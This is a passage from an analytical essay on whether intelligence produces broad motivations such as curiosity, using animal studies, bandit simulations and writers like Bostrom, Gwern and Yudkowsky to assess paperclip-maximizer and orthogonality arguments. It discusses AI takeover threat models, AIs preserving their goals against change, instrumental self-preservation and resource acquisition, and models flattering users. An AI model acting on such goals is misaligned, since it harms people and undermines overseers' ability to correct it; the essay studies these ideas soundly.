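| 1 in 4 chance of 9 coins, otherwise 1 | 2 | −1 | Stays with A | Tries B |
| 1 in 20 chance of 9 coins, otherwise 1 | 100 | 16.2 | Tries B | Stays with A |
| Certain to pay 3 coins | 10 | −2 | Stays with A | Tries B |

In the second row, the agent with the bonus discovers something too late to profit from it. In the third row, B is probably bad, so the bonus doesn't make up for the low expected payment on the next pull (1.4 coins). But with 100 pulls left, even a small chance of finding a better lever is worth taking.

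The last row is the clearest test of curiosity as an end in itself, because the agent has nothing to learn from B. The agent with the bonus still gives up 2 coins to pull it, much as the thirsty monkeys gave up water for information they could not use. With an endless supply of new levers that each paid 3 coins, this agent would earn 300 coins instead of 500 in 100 pulls.

The third row, by contrast, shows a failure of foresight and has nothing to do with wanting novelty. An agent could calculate perfectly and also value a new lever at 3 coins, and it would then try B in all four situations. So being able to calculate the value of information makes curiosity unnecessary for getting coins, but does not rule it out.

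An agent can explore an enormous amount purely as a means to another goal. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a superintelligence that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake. It might spend a million years and a whole galaxy's resources trying every plausible recipe, then eat the best one forever once further trials were no longer worth the resources.

### When exact calculation is impossible

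An agent can calculate exactly what to do only in toy examples. Suppose it has ten levers, each of which pays one coin with some unknown probability. After 100 pulls, there are about 5 × 10²¹ possible tallies of wins and losses across the levers, and a direct calculation would have to consider what to do after each of them. For simple levers, a mathematical shortcut lets the agent assess each one separately. But that shortcut generally fails when one action changes what later actions can achieve, as actions usually do in a forest or a laboratory.

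Peterson and Verstynen (2021), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, propose avoiding the dilemma by treating learning as a goal in itself. Their rule is to explore when information is worth more than reward, and otherwise to seek reward. Their proof that this rule is optimal assumes that learning already counts as a goal, so it does not show that an agent that wants only reward would do better by becoming curious.

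A 2009 result by Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng is more relevant to that agent. As Sorg and colleagues describe it, if an agent gets a bonus for each action, and the bonus shrinks as the agent repeats that action, its performance will catch up with an ideal calculator's reasonably quickly. So a curiosity-like bonus can be a good substitute for a calculation that nobody can carry out.

But an agent can also roughly estimate how useful it would be to investigate something. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that a mind could notice that odd things sometimes turn out to be useful for reasons nobody foresaw, and adopt a policy for investigating them. It might always investigate a strange squawking noise, but investigate a discolored patch of ground only when that takes little effort. It could then adjust the policy based on which investigations proved useful. This policy is a shortcut, but an instrumental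 one, because the agent would drop it if it stopped being useful.

### Whether a shortcut must become a terminal motivation

Some shortcuts don't involve a new drive. Moving at random got the forgetful bird far more worms than being rewarded only for eating, and Dulberg's four networks explored because their needs conflicted. An agent may also explore because it is too optimistic. If it starts by believing that B pays 10 coins, it will try B once and correct its belief, without valuing novelty.

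In 1999 Andrew Ng and colleagues described a kind of extra reward that speeds up learning without changing which behavior is best in the long run. Singh and colleagues explain that adding such a reward is equivalent to changing the learner's initial expectations. It can therefore work like optimism, and its effect fades with experience. They argue that it would often fade too soon. An interest in boxes that faded during 10,000 steps without food would be gone before it became useful, and the forgetful bird needed to keep searching for its whole life.

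In animals, a shortcut that has to last is most plausibly a terminal motivation, like a kitten's urge to pounce. The simulations don't prove that it has to be one, and an agent that understood what the shortcut was for could keep using it purely as a means.

A commenter on Soares's post replies that this overlooks how an agent becomes so capable. A superintelligence could plan its own exploration, but a drive to explore may help a less capable system learn enough to become superintelligent. The drive might then remain after the agent stopped needing it. If Anyone Builds It accepts that an AI might start with such a drive, but suggests that the AI could well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

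Whether it would do so depends on whether it values discovery or only the results. According to the same page, an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to start wanting happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wants discoveries for their own sake has a reason to keep wanting them, and a footnote on the page makes an exception for AIs that prefer to explore in an emotional way. For example, if the agent with the novelty bonus could foresee 100 pulls with a new 3-coin lever available each time, it would value those pulls at 600 by its current standards. Without the bonus it would pull lever A every time, which it now values at only 500, so removing the bonus would look like a loss.

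## What the animal evidence says about single-goal maximizers

If selection for intelligence did broaden animals' motivations, the implications for the paperclip maximizer would depend on which claim about it is in dispute. The claim could be that such an agent is possible, that realistic selection or training is likely to produce one, or that it would keep its narrow goal once it was intelligent enough to examine and change itself.

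### Possible, likely and lasting

The argument that a paperclip maximizer is possible doesn't rely on evidence about animals. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have little trouble working out how to make a great many, and an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could use the same reasoning. Arbital also gives a stronger form of the thesis, that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal adds no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. Even this seems to be a claim about what someone could design, not about what evolution or training tends to produce.

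Readers of the orthogonality thesis often confuse what is possible with what is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this partly to the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated". In one of the post's polls, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In another, worded differently, 10 of 13 chose an answer about what is theoretically possible. The polls are too small to show which reading is more common. But the post is right that showing a narrow maximizer is possible provides almost no evidence about how likely one is.

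Animals may provide some evidence about how likely single-goal maximizers are, but less than it might seem. As far as biologists know, no animal is one, from sea slugs to apes, so their absence may reflect natural selection more than intelligence. The same post notes that when every known case of something has the same cause, the evidence supports two opposite guesses, that a different cause would produce something different or that nothing else could produce it at all. Training might produce intelligent agents with narrow goals because it isn't evolution, or general intelligence might require some of the motivations that evolved with it. For example, an agent might be unable to predict social behavior well without some real sense of social responsibility. Animals can't settle which guess is right, because evolution produced all of them.

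We can learn even less from animals about whether a narrow goal would last, since a crow can't decide to stop wanting food. Bostrom argues that an agent usually has a reason to protect its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. But he allows that an agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or discard part of its goals if storing that part uses more resources than its likely value justifies. Reflection could therefore add or remove final goals.

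### Intelligence may allow broad motivations without requiring them

Bostrom notes that a very simple system might lack the memory for complex motivations. Such motivations must also connect to the agent's decision-making, and making that connection may take some intelligence. So the animal evidence could mean that broad motivations require some intelligence, without implying that an intelligent agent must have them.

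Intelligent species could have more motivations on average even if intelligence doesn't require them, which could mislead someone comparing species. Suppose simple animals have one to three terminal motivations and intelligent animals have one to nine, with each number equally common within its group. Simple animals would average two and intelligent animals five, but one in nine intelligent species would still have a single motivation. If intelligence required broad motivations, no intelligent species would have just one. Real animals can't be used to test this, because natural selection seems to give even the simplest of them several motivations.

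The limit on memory is also probably too low to explain much about crows and apes. The sea slug *Pleurobranchaea* feeds but spares its own eggs, and crabs can weigh a reward against a risk of injury. If these animals have room for several motivations, a pigeon surely does too, so a crow wouldn't need its larger brain to have several.

Agents with narrow goals might also tend not to have general intelligence because it takes a lot of resources. *Orthogonality is expensive* points out that an agent doesn't need to learn about parts of its environment that don't affect its reward. This can produce specialized abilities, such as the mountain chickadee's memory for stored food. But the argument applies best to goals that are small as well as narrow. An agent trying to turn the whole planet into paperclips would need to know about mining, politics and war, so very little would be irrelevant to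 it.

### How one goal can produce many kinds of behavior

A single-goal maximizer would do many different things. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. For similar reasons, such agents would value many kinds of information.

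An agent can do all of this without having a drive to do it. Bostrom notes that filing a tax return helps people achieve many of their aims, but that one would not normally say they have a drive to file one. The final goal can also be small. An agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that it had made them properly, acquiring more resources for better tests, as long as it had nothing more useful to do. Someone watching might conclude that it was interested in measurement for its own sake.

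Broad behavior is therefore weak evidence of plural motivations. Suppose that 95% of agents with plural motivations explore and that 90% of single-goal maximizers do too. If we initially thought an agent was equally likely to be either, seeing it explore would raise the probability of plural motivations only from 50% to about 51%. Giving something up for useless information would be much better evidence. If half of the agents with plural motivations did that, compared with 5% of single-goal maximizers, seeing it would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%. (These percentages are invented.) Bostrom's account supports the assumption that single-goal maximizers would rarely do this, because information that will never affect a decision is worth nothing to an agent that values knowledge only as a means.

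The difficulty is greatest with very intelligent agents. Bostrom expects them to be better at recognizing what would be useful, so they can have instrumental reasons for behavior that has no obvious purpose. A bumblebee that rolls a ball is very unlikely to be carrying out a long-term plan, but a superintelligence might roll one to measure friction. The same behavior can therefore be better evidence of a terminal motivation in a bee than in a superintelligence, which is the kind of agent that the argument from animals is meant to apply to.

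Gathering information and becoming more intelligent do not always help an agent achieve its goals. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life, and then digests part of its brain. Bostrom uses this example to show that an agent can do better with less intelligence when intelligence takes a lot of resources and is no longer needed.

### Would competition eliminate narrow goals?

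The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* is about which goals would last. Its author, who writes as lumpenspace, accepts that intelligence doesn't make an agent moral, but denies that we should expect an agent that keeps improving itself to stay devoted to a simple goal it happened to acquire in training. The argument has roughly four steps:

1. An agent understands its goal through its concepts, and those change as it learns.
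2. An agent with a goal like making paperclips must keep translating that goal into its new concepts, which uses resources.
3. Agents that want intelligence and more options for their own sake avoid this burden and cope better with the unexpected.
4. Competition therefore favors those agents over narrow maximizers.

The point about concepts is plausible. "Paperclip" is an everyday word for a piece of bent wire that holds paper together. An agent that came to describe the world in terms of advanced physics would have to decide which arrangements of matter counted as paperclips, and whether they still counted if there was no paper left to hold.

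The essay's further evidence that goals change with understanding is that the human urge to explore the next valley has grown into an urge to map the radiation left over from the early universe. But people who study the universe still want to eat, as the essay more or less acknowledges. The example is evidence that old motivations can extend to new things, but not that they disappear. Humans were also probably curious to begin with, so the example doesn't show what would happen to an agent that wanted only paperclips.

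It is harder to say whether translating a goal would slow an agent's growth enough to matter. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a rival that wants intelligence start out the same size. The rival grows by 10% a year, and the paperclip maximizer grows by 9.9% because it spends a little effort on translation. After a century, the paperclip maximizer would be 91% as large as its rival. After a thousand years, it would be only 40% as large. A small difference in growth could therefore decide a very long competition but would matter little in a short one. The rival might have to translate its goal too, since an agent that wants intelligence has to decide what counts as intelligence as its concepts change.

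The usual objection is that a paperclip maximizer could do science and acquire computers while they were useful, without valuing them for their own sake. The essay accepts that such an agent would at first behave much like one that did value them, but argues that agents are also selected for motivations that still work when they encounter things nobody foresaw. That is a reasonable argument for curiosity in agents with limited foresight, like the simulated bird that needed a novelty bonus to keep finding worms. But the bonus stopped helping once the bird could plan far enough ahead, and the essay is about agents with far more foresight than that.

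### Ants, unneeded intelligence and early victory

One commenter objected to the essay by pointing to ants, which are very successful because they are well suited to their particular surroundings. If small artificial agents could reproduce quickly with very few resources and copy useful mechanisms from their competitors, huge numbers of simple, varied agents might outcompete a few very intelligent ones.

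The essay's author replied that ants are not competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer about who ends up with the most power, but it seems to switch the measure of success from survival to power. The essay's claim was about agents that arise, persist and compete in rich environments, and ants have persisted for a very long time.

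A related objection is that thinking uses energy, so selection works against unneeded intelligence. The commenter who raised it thought this might help explain why evolution took so long to produce humans. In the extreme case, the winners could be self-copying space probes with just enough intelligence to spread. Another commenter replied that intelligence can bring in more energy than it uses, and that humans, who think more than any other species on Earth, also control the most energy. Both points fit the animal evidence. Large-brained guppies learned some things faster but had smaller guts, and natural selection has produced many more species of insects than of apes. Selection favors intelligence where the benefit is large enough, but the essay's argument needs a stronger claim than that.

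The essay acknowledges that the possibility of an early victory is a strong objection, because a narrow maximizer doesn't have to win every future competition if it can win once and then prevent any more. The essay's answer is that permanent control would be extremely demanding, since the winner would have to maintain itself, watch for threats and keep its own descendants obedient. That is a good reason to think the winner would have to be intelligent, but not that it would value intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maximizer without rivals could do whatever thinking it needed to protect its paperclips.

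The author also thinks an agent intelligent enough to take over the world would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter replied that the agent could notice this and not care. People know that evolution gave them a taste for sugar and a love of their children, and most don't give up either for that reason.

The essay lists findings that would count against its argument. One would be that, in complex environments, agents with rigid, narrow goals routinely beat agents that pursue intelligence. Another would be that increasingly capable AI models keep pursuing exactly what they were trained to pursue, even after their understanding of the world changes a great deal.

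### Land and Taylor on how intelligence changes goals

Pollack's essay *Of Machines and Monkeys* borrows its main idea from the philosopher Nick Land. According to Land, the only real purposes are the things that help with almost any goal, such as self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity. Pollack quotes his claim that nature has never produced a terminal value except through "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", which means that whatever an animal wants for its own sake began as a means to something else.

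Evidence from animals supports part of this. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, the best reward functions made opening boxes rewarding because it later led to food, and selection probably made pouncing attractive to kittens for a similar reason. But the things that became ends are mostly specific. Natural selection gave animals a desire for sugar and warmth, and gave one beetle a desire for large, brown, shiny objects. If useful things become ends, an intelligent agent could end up with many odd ones, and intelligence need not be among them. Land could answer that evolution hasn't finished and that intelligence will eventually win, but he would need evidence from something other than the animals alive today.

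Jessica Taylor's "obliqueness thesis" falls between Land's position and the strong form of the orthogonality thesis. Taylor argues that an agent can't be neatly divided into beliefs, which improve as it becomes more intelligent, and values, which stay the same. In Taylor's view, some of what we call values will change as the agent learns, but different agents won't all arrive at the same values. The table shows what each view predicts about an agent that starts out wanting only paperclips.

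| View | What happens to its goal as it becomes more intelligent |
|---|---|
| Strong orthogonality | Nothing need happen, because intelligence doesn't make the goal harder to keep |
| Taylor | The goal probably changes, in a direction that depends partly on where it started |
| Land and the 2026 essay | The goal tends to give way to wanting more intelligence |

Taylor's view fits the animal evidence best, at least partly because it predicts the least. Crows, apes and octopuses share some interests, such as handling new objects, but their wants differ in many other ways. This is weak support, though, because the animals also differ in their bodies, diets and social lives, and none has reflected on its goals.

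### A survey of intelligence and coherence

Paperclip scenarios usually assume that a superintelligence would be single-minded and highly coherent. In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein tested whether more intelligent things are more coherent by asking people to judge animals, humans, organizations and AI models. He suspected that they are less coherent, an idea he called the hot mess theory.

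The fourteen participants all had a doctorate or were working toward one, and all had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them made lists of AI models, nonhuman organisms, well-known people and human institutions, with 60 entries in total. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the five who ranked intelligence had also listed the organisms. Nobody knew the hypothesis, and each person received the entries in a random order.

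The people ranking intelligence were told to consider how capable something was, rather than how well it used that capability. Those ranking coherence considered how well a single fixed utility function could explain something's behavior, how well the behavior fitted a consistent set of goals, and how far the thing was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein then averaged the ranks.

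Living creatures that people ranked higher on average for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The same was true of organizations and AI models. At a given level of estimated intelligence, people judged AI models to be much less coherent than living creatures. But people's rankings of coherence varied widely, while their rankings of intelligence were similar, which suggests that they understood the question about coherence in different ways.

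Sohl-Dickstein presents this as a pilot study and suggests that it could mislead because we understand fewer of the actions of more intelligent animals. Crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but seem less so to us. Critics have made a similar point about simple things. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that a rock and a broken AI model that always gives the same answer both count as extremely coherent by this kind of definition. (The title refers to *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which follows up the survey with measurements of AI models.) Another critic imagined an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The tree wouldn't pull the lever when it was dry, so it is not very good at pursuing goals, but people might still call it coherent because its behavior is so easy to describe.

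More intelligent creatures also encounter more kinds of situations and can respond in more ways, so they have more opportunities to seem inconsistent, even if they pursue their goals better than simpler creatures do. Separately, if organizations become well known for being either very intelligent or very coherent, the two qualities could seem to conflict in a list of famous organizations even if they were unrelated in organizations generally.

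One utility function can cover several needs, so even a perfect measure of coherence would not show how many things an animal wants. Sohl-Dickstein suggests measuring coherence in living things by the share of a scarce resource, such as time or food, that they spend on activities not directly linked to survival and reproduction. A playful kitten might then count as incoherent, though he notes that it is unclear how to classify play. The more serious problem is that this measure is based on fitness rather than the animal's own goals, so an animal that devoted itself to play could score as incoherent while pursuing its goals very consistently.

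Less coherent agents are not necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein proposes that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applied 90% of it coherently would score 9, while one with a capability of 100 that applied half would score 50. He still thinks incoherent AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to take over the world. Critics replied that humans are incoherent by his account, yet have taken over most of the Earth.

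### A mind with 200 wants

Even if animals did show that intelligence brings many motivations, we would still have little reason to feel safe. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that wants 200 different things, none of them humanlike. These include a kind of symmetry that people wouldn't recognize as symmetry, and computer code that uses memory elegantly. Wanting such code once helped the AI achieve some other goal, and training made the preference permanent. The AI chooses the action with the highest total score across all 200 wants. *If Anyone Builds It* offers this as an illustration of a nonhuman mind, not as a forecast.

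This AI has far more terminal motivations than the paperclip maximizer, but none of its 200 wants is about whether people are alive or happy. If it left farmland or power stations to humans, it couldn't use them for symmetry, elegant code or the other 198 things it wants. Instrumental convergence also applies, because more energy and computing power would probably help with most of these wants.

Whether so many wants would include some concern for people depends on how likely each one is to be such a concern. If each of the 200 had an independent 1% chance of being a concern for human welfare, the chance of at least one would be about 87%. If each had a 0.01% chance, it would be about 2%. Nobody knows which figure is closer, and the number of wants matters much less than how an AI comes to have them. A single concern might also count for little among the other wants, or be a distorted version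 of what we would hope for. For example, an AI that wanted to see people smile could be bad for us, much as beer bottles are bad for the beetles.

Animals can also make having many motivations seem safer than it is, because many of their wants are easy to satisfy for a while. A koala that has eaten enough leaves stops eating and rests. Having several wants helps to limit each one, since an animal that is eating can't look for a mate. But an AI with 200 insatiable wants might divide the whole Earth among them, leaving no more room for people than an AI that wanted only paperclips would.

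Curiosity or playfulness in an AI wouldn't necessarily help either. Salmon-eating killer whales sometimes chase porpoises to death, even though they don't need them for food.

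## How training an AI differs from natural selection

Premise 5 of the argument from animals is that whatever broadened the motivations of intelligent animals also operates when developers train an AI for general capability. Whether this is true depends on what the cause was. For example, if animals evolved curiosity because each one has to learn about the world from scratch, an AI that starts with everything earlier AIs learned may have little use for curiosity.

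### How developers make current models

A language model is a neural network with billions or trillions of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly written by people. They use gradient descent, which calculates for each batch of text how a small change to each weight would have affected the model's predictions, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved them.

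The next stage is reinforcement learning, which makes behavior more likely if it earned a high score. Some scores come from tasks that a computer can check. Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who describes how models practice on math and programming puzzles and develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as splitting a problem into intermediate calculations. Other scores come from human approval, which makes the model give more answers of the kind people prefer.

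Karpathy argues in *The space of minds* that animal intelligence is a single point in a large space of possible minds, because natural selection differs so much from the pressures that shape language models. Animals evolved under pressure to keep their bodies in balance, reproduce, gain status, and deal with allies and rivals, and natural selection also tuned their curiosity and play. Language models develop under pressure to imitate text, collect rewards on tasks, and please the average user. Karpathy writes that a model "deeply craves an upvote", but a model could flatter people without wanting approval for its own sake, so his essay is better evidence about the pressures than about the motivations they produce.

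The table shows which kind of motivation each of five differences favors. "Narrow" means only that the difference removes a reason to expect several terminal motivations.

| Natural selection | Training | Favors |
|---|---|---|
| Builds a brain from a small genome | Adjusts every weight directly | Neither |
| Each generation relearns many skills | Developers copy the weights | Narrow |
| Bodily needs run down | Language models have no such needs | Narrow |
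| One failure can kill an animal | One weak skill lowers an average | Narrow, weakly |
| Animals learn mostly from experience and each other | Models learn from human text | Broad |

### A small genome and a large network

The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, much of it repetitive, according to *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That is too little to specify every connection in a brain, so natural selection tends to find compact solutions. The largest version of the language model Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, more than a thousand times the size of the genome.

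Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. Yudkowsky and Soares think evolution made them genuine friends because this was simpler to encode in genes than a complete guide to when betrayal is safe. Gradient descent can give a model a huge number of conversational patterns, so the model could learn to seem friendly in each kind of situation without caring about anyone. The same reasoning applies to curiosity. A genome can't list every object worth investigating, so a general liking for new things is a good substitute. Training, however, could give a model thousands of separate habits for when to look something up.

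This weakens the case for a curiosity drive, but it doesn't make a single goal more likely, because a network that can hold thousands of habits can also hold many odd preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that Llama 3.1 is an enormous collection of fairly shallow, interacting patterns, and a model like that would not be maximizing a single goal. They think this description fits newer models less well. Training also differs from natural selection only in degree here, because gradient descent still has some bias toward simple solutions.

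### The kitten and the robot cat

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues in *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play* that play makes up for a limitation of biology. An adult cat that tripped over its own paws while hunting would starve, so it has to practice as a kitten. It needs this practice only because an adult cat's brain can't be copied into a kitten, and the genome is too small to hold everything the adult learned.

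The makers of a robot cat could copy the same trained network weights into every new body. No two bodies would be exactly alike, but a network trained in simulations that varied each time would have learned to adjust quickly. Gwern expects the robot to be competent within seconds or minutes, while a newborn kitten needs at least half a year.

If play is practice, this is a good objection to expecting machines to play. It is weaker if animals play because they have energy and safety to spare, as Burghardt suggests some do. The contrast with animals is also less sharp than the example implies. In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy points out that a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth. Evolution must have built in much of that skill.

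Copying a network also copies its motivations. The first robot cat's network would still have to learn to hunt, and if a liking for practice helped it learn, every copy would have the same liking, even though the copies wouldn't need to play to acquire the skill.

### Needs that run down

Animals run short of water and energy, so even the simplest of them evolved several drives. A language model has no bodily supplies that can run short. Gwern notes that GPT-4 performed very well even though its design didn't explicitly include bodily drives.

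A language model is trained without bodily needs, which are one of the main sources of plural motivations in animals. A delivery robot would need to recharge its battery, but it might do so only to keep delivering parcels. Bodily needs have little to do with intelligence, though, since even a sea slug has them. Their absence from a language model is therefore not much evidence about motivations that might come with intelligence, such as curiosity.

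Rivalry is another source of animal motivations that training may lack. *The Selfish Machine* describes natural selection as so competitive that intelligent aliens would plausibly share human vices such as selfishness and a hunger for power. Optimists about AI reply that this reasoning doesn't apply to machines that people build. A model doesn't need to win mates or drive off rivals to predict text, though the text it predicts includes many descriptions of people doing these things.

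### Dying and scoring badly

Karpathy argues that animals are under more pressure to be generally capable because, for them, "failing at any task means death". A language model can be bad at something and still be useful. His example is counting the letter r in "strawberry", a task language models became known for getting wrong.

Natural selection eliminates animals that lose their desire for water, but training can leave a model with no inclination to do one of its tasks. Suppose an animal has ten needs and a 99% chance of meeting each one this year. Its chance of meeting them all and surviving is about 90%, but this falls to zero if it stops looking for water, however good it is at everything else. A model that scores 99% on each of ten tasks would still average about 89% if it failed one completely.

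Karpathy exaggerates, because a crow that can't solve a puzzle usually looks for food elsewhere. Uneven skills are also weak evidence of narrow motivations, since a model could have many motivations and be bad at satisfying some of them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect even very capable systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. They doubt that general intelligence is a single quantity. If they are right, training a model to do well on many tasks may not select for the capacity that evolved in apes, which is another problem for premise 5.

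### Learning from people who want many things

A language model learns from text written by people who want food, friends, status, knowledge and much else. To predict what they will write next, the model has to represent these wants in some way. In his interview with Patel, Karpathy calls language models "ghosts" because they come from imitating people rather than from evolution. Learning from human text is the only difference in the table that favors broad motivations.

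Yudkowsky and Soares object that predicting a motivation doesn't require having it. A model can learn what drunk people say without becoming drunk. They compare the model to someone shut in a box with trillions of examples of alien conversation, who could become very good at predicting the aliens while remaining quite unlike them.

Reinforcement learning can connect what a model represents to what it does. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, gives the example of models that recognize when a distressed user has an irrational belief and gently question it. It notes that models sometimes encourage the delusion instead, because developers also train them to be pleasant to talk to. The text a model is trained on gives it many humanlike patterns of motivation to draw on, and later training affects which of them guide its behavior. It is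 harder to tell whether the model then has these motivations for their own sake.

If models do get plural motivations from text, this supports the conclusion of the argument from animals but not premise 5. A small, not very capable model that learned from the same text would also imitate people who want many things. The breadth would come from the people who wrote the text, and an equally intelligent AI that had learned only from simulated physics might not have it.

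### Gwern's conditions for curiosity

Gwern regards curiosity as something that appears when it helps an agent get reward, and gives four conditions for this:

- The surroundings are unpredictable enough that neither evolution nor a fixed routine can deal with them, but not so unpredictable that learning is useless.
- The agent can use what it learns to get more reward.
- The agent lives long enough to recover the cost of learning.
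- The agent can remember what it discovers.

Gwern writes that curiosity stops being useful and doesn't emerge if any of these is missing. The animal evidence fits the list fairly well. Young orangutans, with decades ahead of them, approached the honey-filled log much sooner than adult males. Octopuses explore despite their short lives, but lifespan matters only relative to how long learning takes.

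*Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2025) tested similar conditions on an AI. The researchers trained a small version of Llama only to get reward, with no bonus for exploring. In one task, the agent chose among three levers that each paid out with an unknown probability. In the other, it crossed a grid with holes in it to reach a goal. After each round, there was some chance that the payout probabilities or the grid would change. The table shows the agent's scores, where 0 is the average for random choices and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best choices.

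| Average rounds before a change | Levers | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agent also scored lower with less memory. The lever score fell to about zero when the agent could see only the last 32 items of its history, and the grid score fell from 0.67 to 0.12 when the researchers cut its memory from 1,024 items to 256.

These scores measure exploration only indirectly. When the lever probabilities changed after every round, a standard method that explores by design also scored about zero, because nothing it discovered stayed true. The low scores therefore show that exploring had become useless, but not that the agent had stopped exploring, so they support only half of Gwern's claim.

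Rentschler and Roberts also trained an agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so that it gained nothing from information it could use later. More surprisingly, this agent did about as well with the levers as before, though its grid score was only 0.41. Its choices were erratic when it had little experience of a set of levers and became steadier as it gained more. It seems to have explored as a side effect of uncertainty, without having a drive to explore or calculating what exploring was worth.

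The researchers did some of the exploring for the agent by training it on data from random actions. The experiment therefore can't show that an agent would learn as well if it had to gather its own data without a novelty bonus. It also doesn't show what the trained agent valued. Gwern expects agents of this kind to look curious while placing no value on information for its own sake. One way to check would be to test whether the agent gives up reward for useless information, as the thirsty monkeys did, but Rentschler and Roberts did not try this.

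### A fleet that shares what it learns

Gwern argues that machines that pool their experience need even less curiosity. The two levers from "Why natural selection would build several drives" illustrate this. Lever A pays 5 coins, and the untried lever B has a one in four chance of paying 9 and otherwise pays 1. With two pulls left, an agent acting alone should stay with A.

Now suppose 1,000 robots with identical levers each have two pulls left and share what they learn. If one robot tries B while the rest pull A, the fleet loses an average of 2 coins on the first pull. On the second pull, every robot can use the better lever, which gains the fleet an average of 1,000 coins. But if every robot had a novelty bonus that made it try B, the fleet would lose an average of 2,000 coins on the first pull and still gain only 1,000 on the second. Because the robots share what they learn, one robot's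 exploration is far more valuable to the fleet, but it is wasteful for every robot to be curious.

Two of Gwern's four conditions still apply fully to the fleet, which must have something new to learn and some way to use it. The other two no longer apply to each robot, because memory can be stored in a shared database and a robot that is about to break down can still discover something that helps the others.

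The fleet still needs a way to divide up exploration. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that agents must respond to each other's discoveries immediately, stick with a plan long enough to learn from it, and try different things. It proposes giving each agent a random seed, a fixed number that makes it interpret the shared data slightly differently. The agents then act on different guesses without any reward for novelty.

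*Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a test in which agents learned to balance a pole on a simulated cart. As the number of agents grew, those with seeds soon achieved a high reward within 20 seconds of learning. Three other methods, each lacking one of the three properties, improved much more slowly or not at all.

Gwern imagines a more extreme design, in which each robot fanatically commits to one theory of the world until it succeeds or destroys itself, and the shared model learns from the result. The pole-balancing test counts somewhat against this design, because in one of the less successful methods, agents stuck with a guess for a whole attempt without using what the others were finding. But the agents that did best had no curiosity drive either, so the test supports Gwern's broader point.

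The more serious limit is that the robots may not face the same problem. *Causal Coordinated Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that the seed method assumes identical environments. If lever B gave each robot a different reward, one robot's discovery wouldn't help the rest, and each would again have to decide for itself. A household robot could learn from the fleet that people often keep spare keys in kitchen drawers, but it would still have to look in its own kitchen, and it might do so only to find the keys.

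### What survives of the analogy

Some of the conditions that made exploration useful to animals also apply to AI. Developers train models on many kinds of tasks, and people then use them on problems the developers never saw. A model working on a long project can remember and use what it found an hour earlier. Models can't calculate the exact value of everything they might investigate, so they could benefit from a shortcut, as the simulated bird with limited foresight did.

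Gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions could also favor broad motivations. A network might learn a general tendency to investigate anything odd more easily than separate rules for odd noises, odd error messages and odd experimental results. This would somewhat resemble natural selection's use of a compact drive, though gradient descent's pressure toward simplicity is weaker.

These similarities are a good reason to expect capable AIs to explore, but a weaker reason to expect them to value exploring for its own sake. Rewards for completing tasks favor exploration only as far as it improves the result. A model that kept investigating after it had enough information could run out of time and score worse. Developers could also reward novelty directly, but then they would have chosen the motivation themselves rather than getting it as a by-product of training for intelligence.

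Human text may also reduce a model's need to explore. Gwern points out that people have already recorded an enormous number of experiments, mistakes and foolish stunts. A model can learn from these without repeating them, whereas a young crow can learn only from its own experience and from watching other crows.

### The dispute over evolution as an analogy

Training and natural selection can produce different results even if the arithmetic is the same, because natural selection changes genes that build a learner, while training changes the learner itself. Some researchers think the two processes are closely related. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, argues that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, which is the direction that raises fitness fastest. Gradient descent would then be a much more efficient way of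 calculating the same kind of change.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution mainly as a warning. Natural selection favored reproduction, yet people use condoms, so developers should not assume that a model will want what they trained it to achieve. They also deny that an AI trained in a simulated tribe would acquire human values. They think even evolution would almost certainly not produce the same values if it started again from jellyfish. These positions are consistent because one example is enough to show that selection for one thing can produce a desire for another, but predicting a particular desire requires knowing what causes it.

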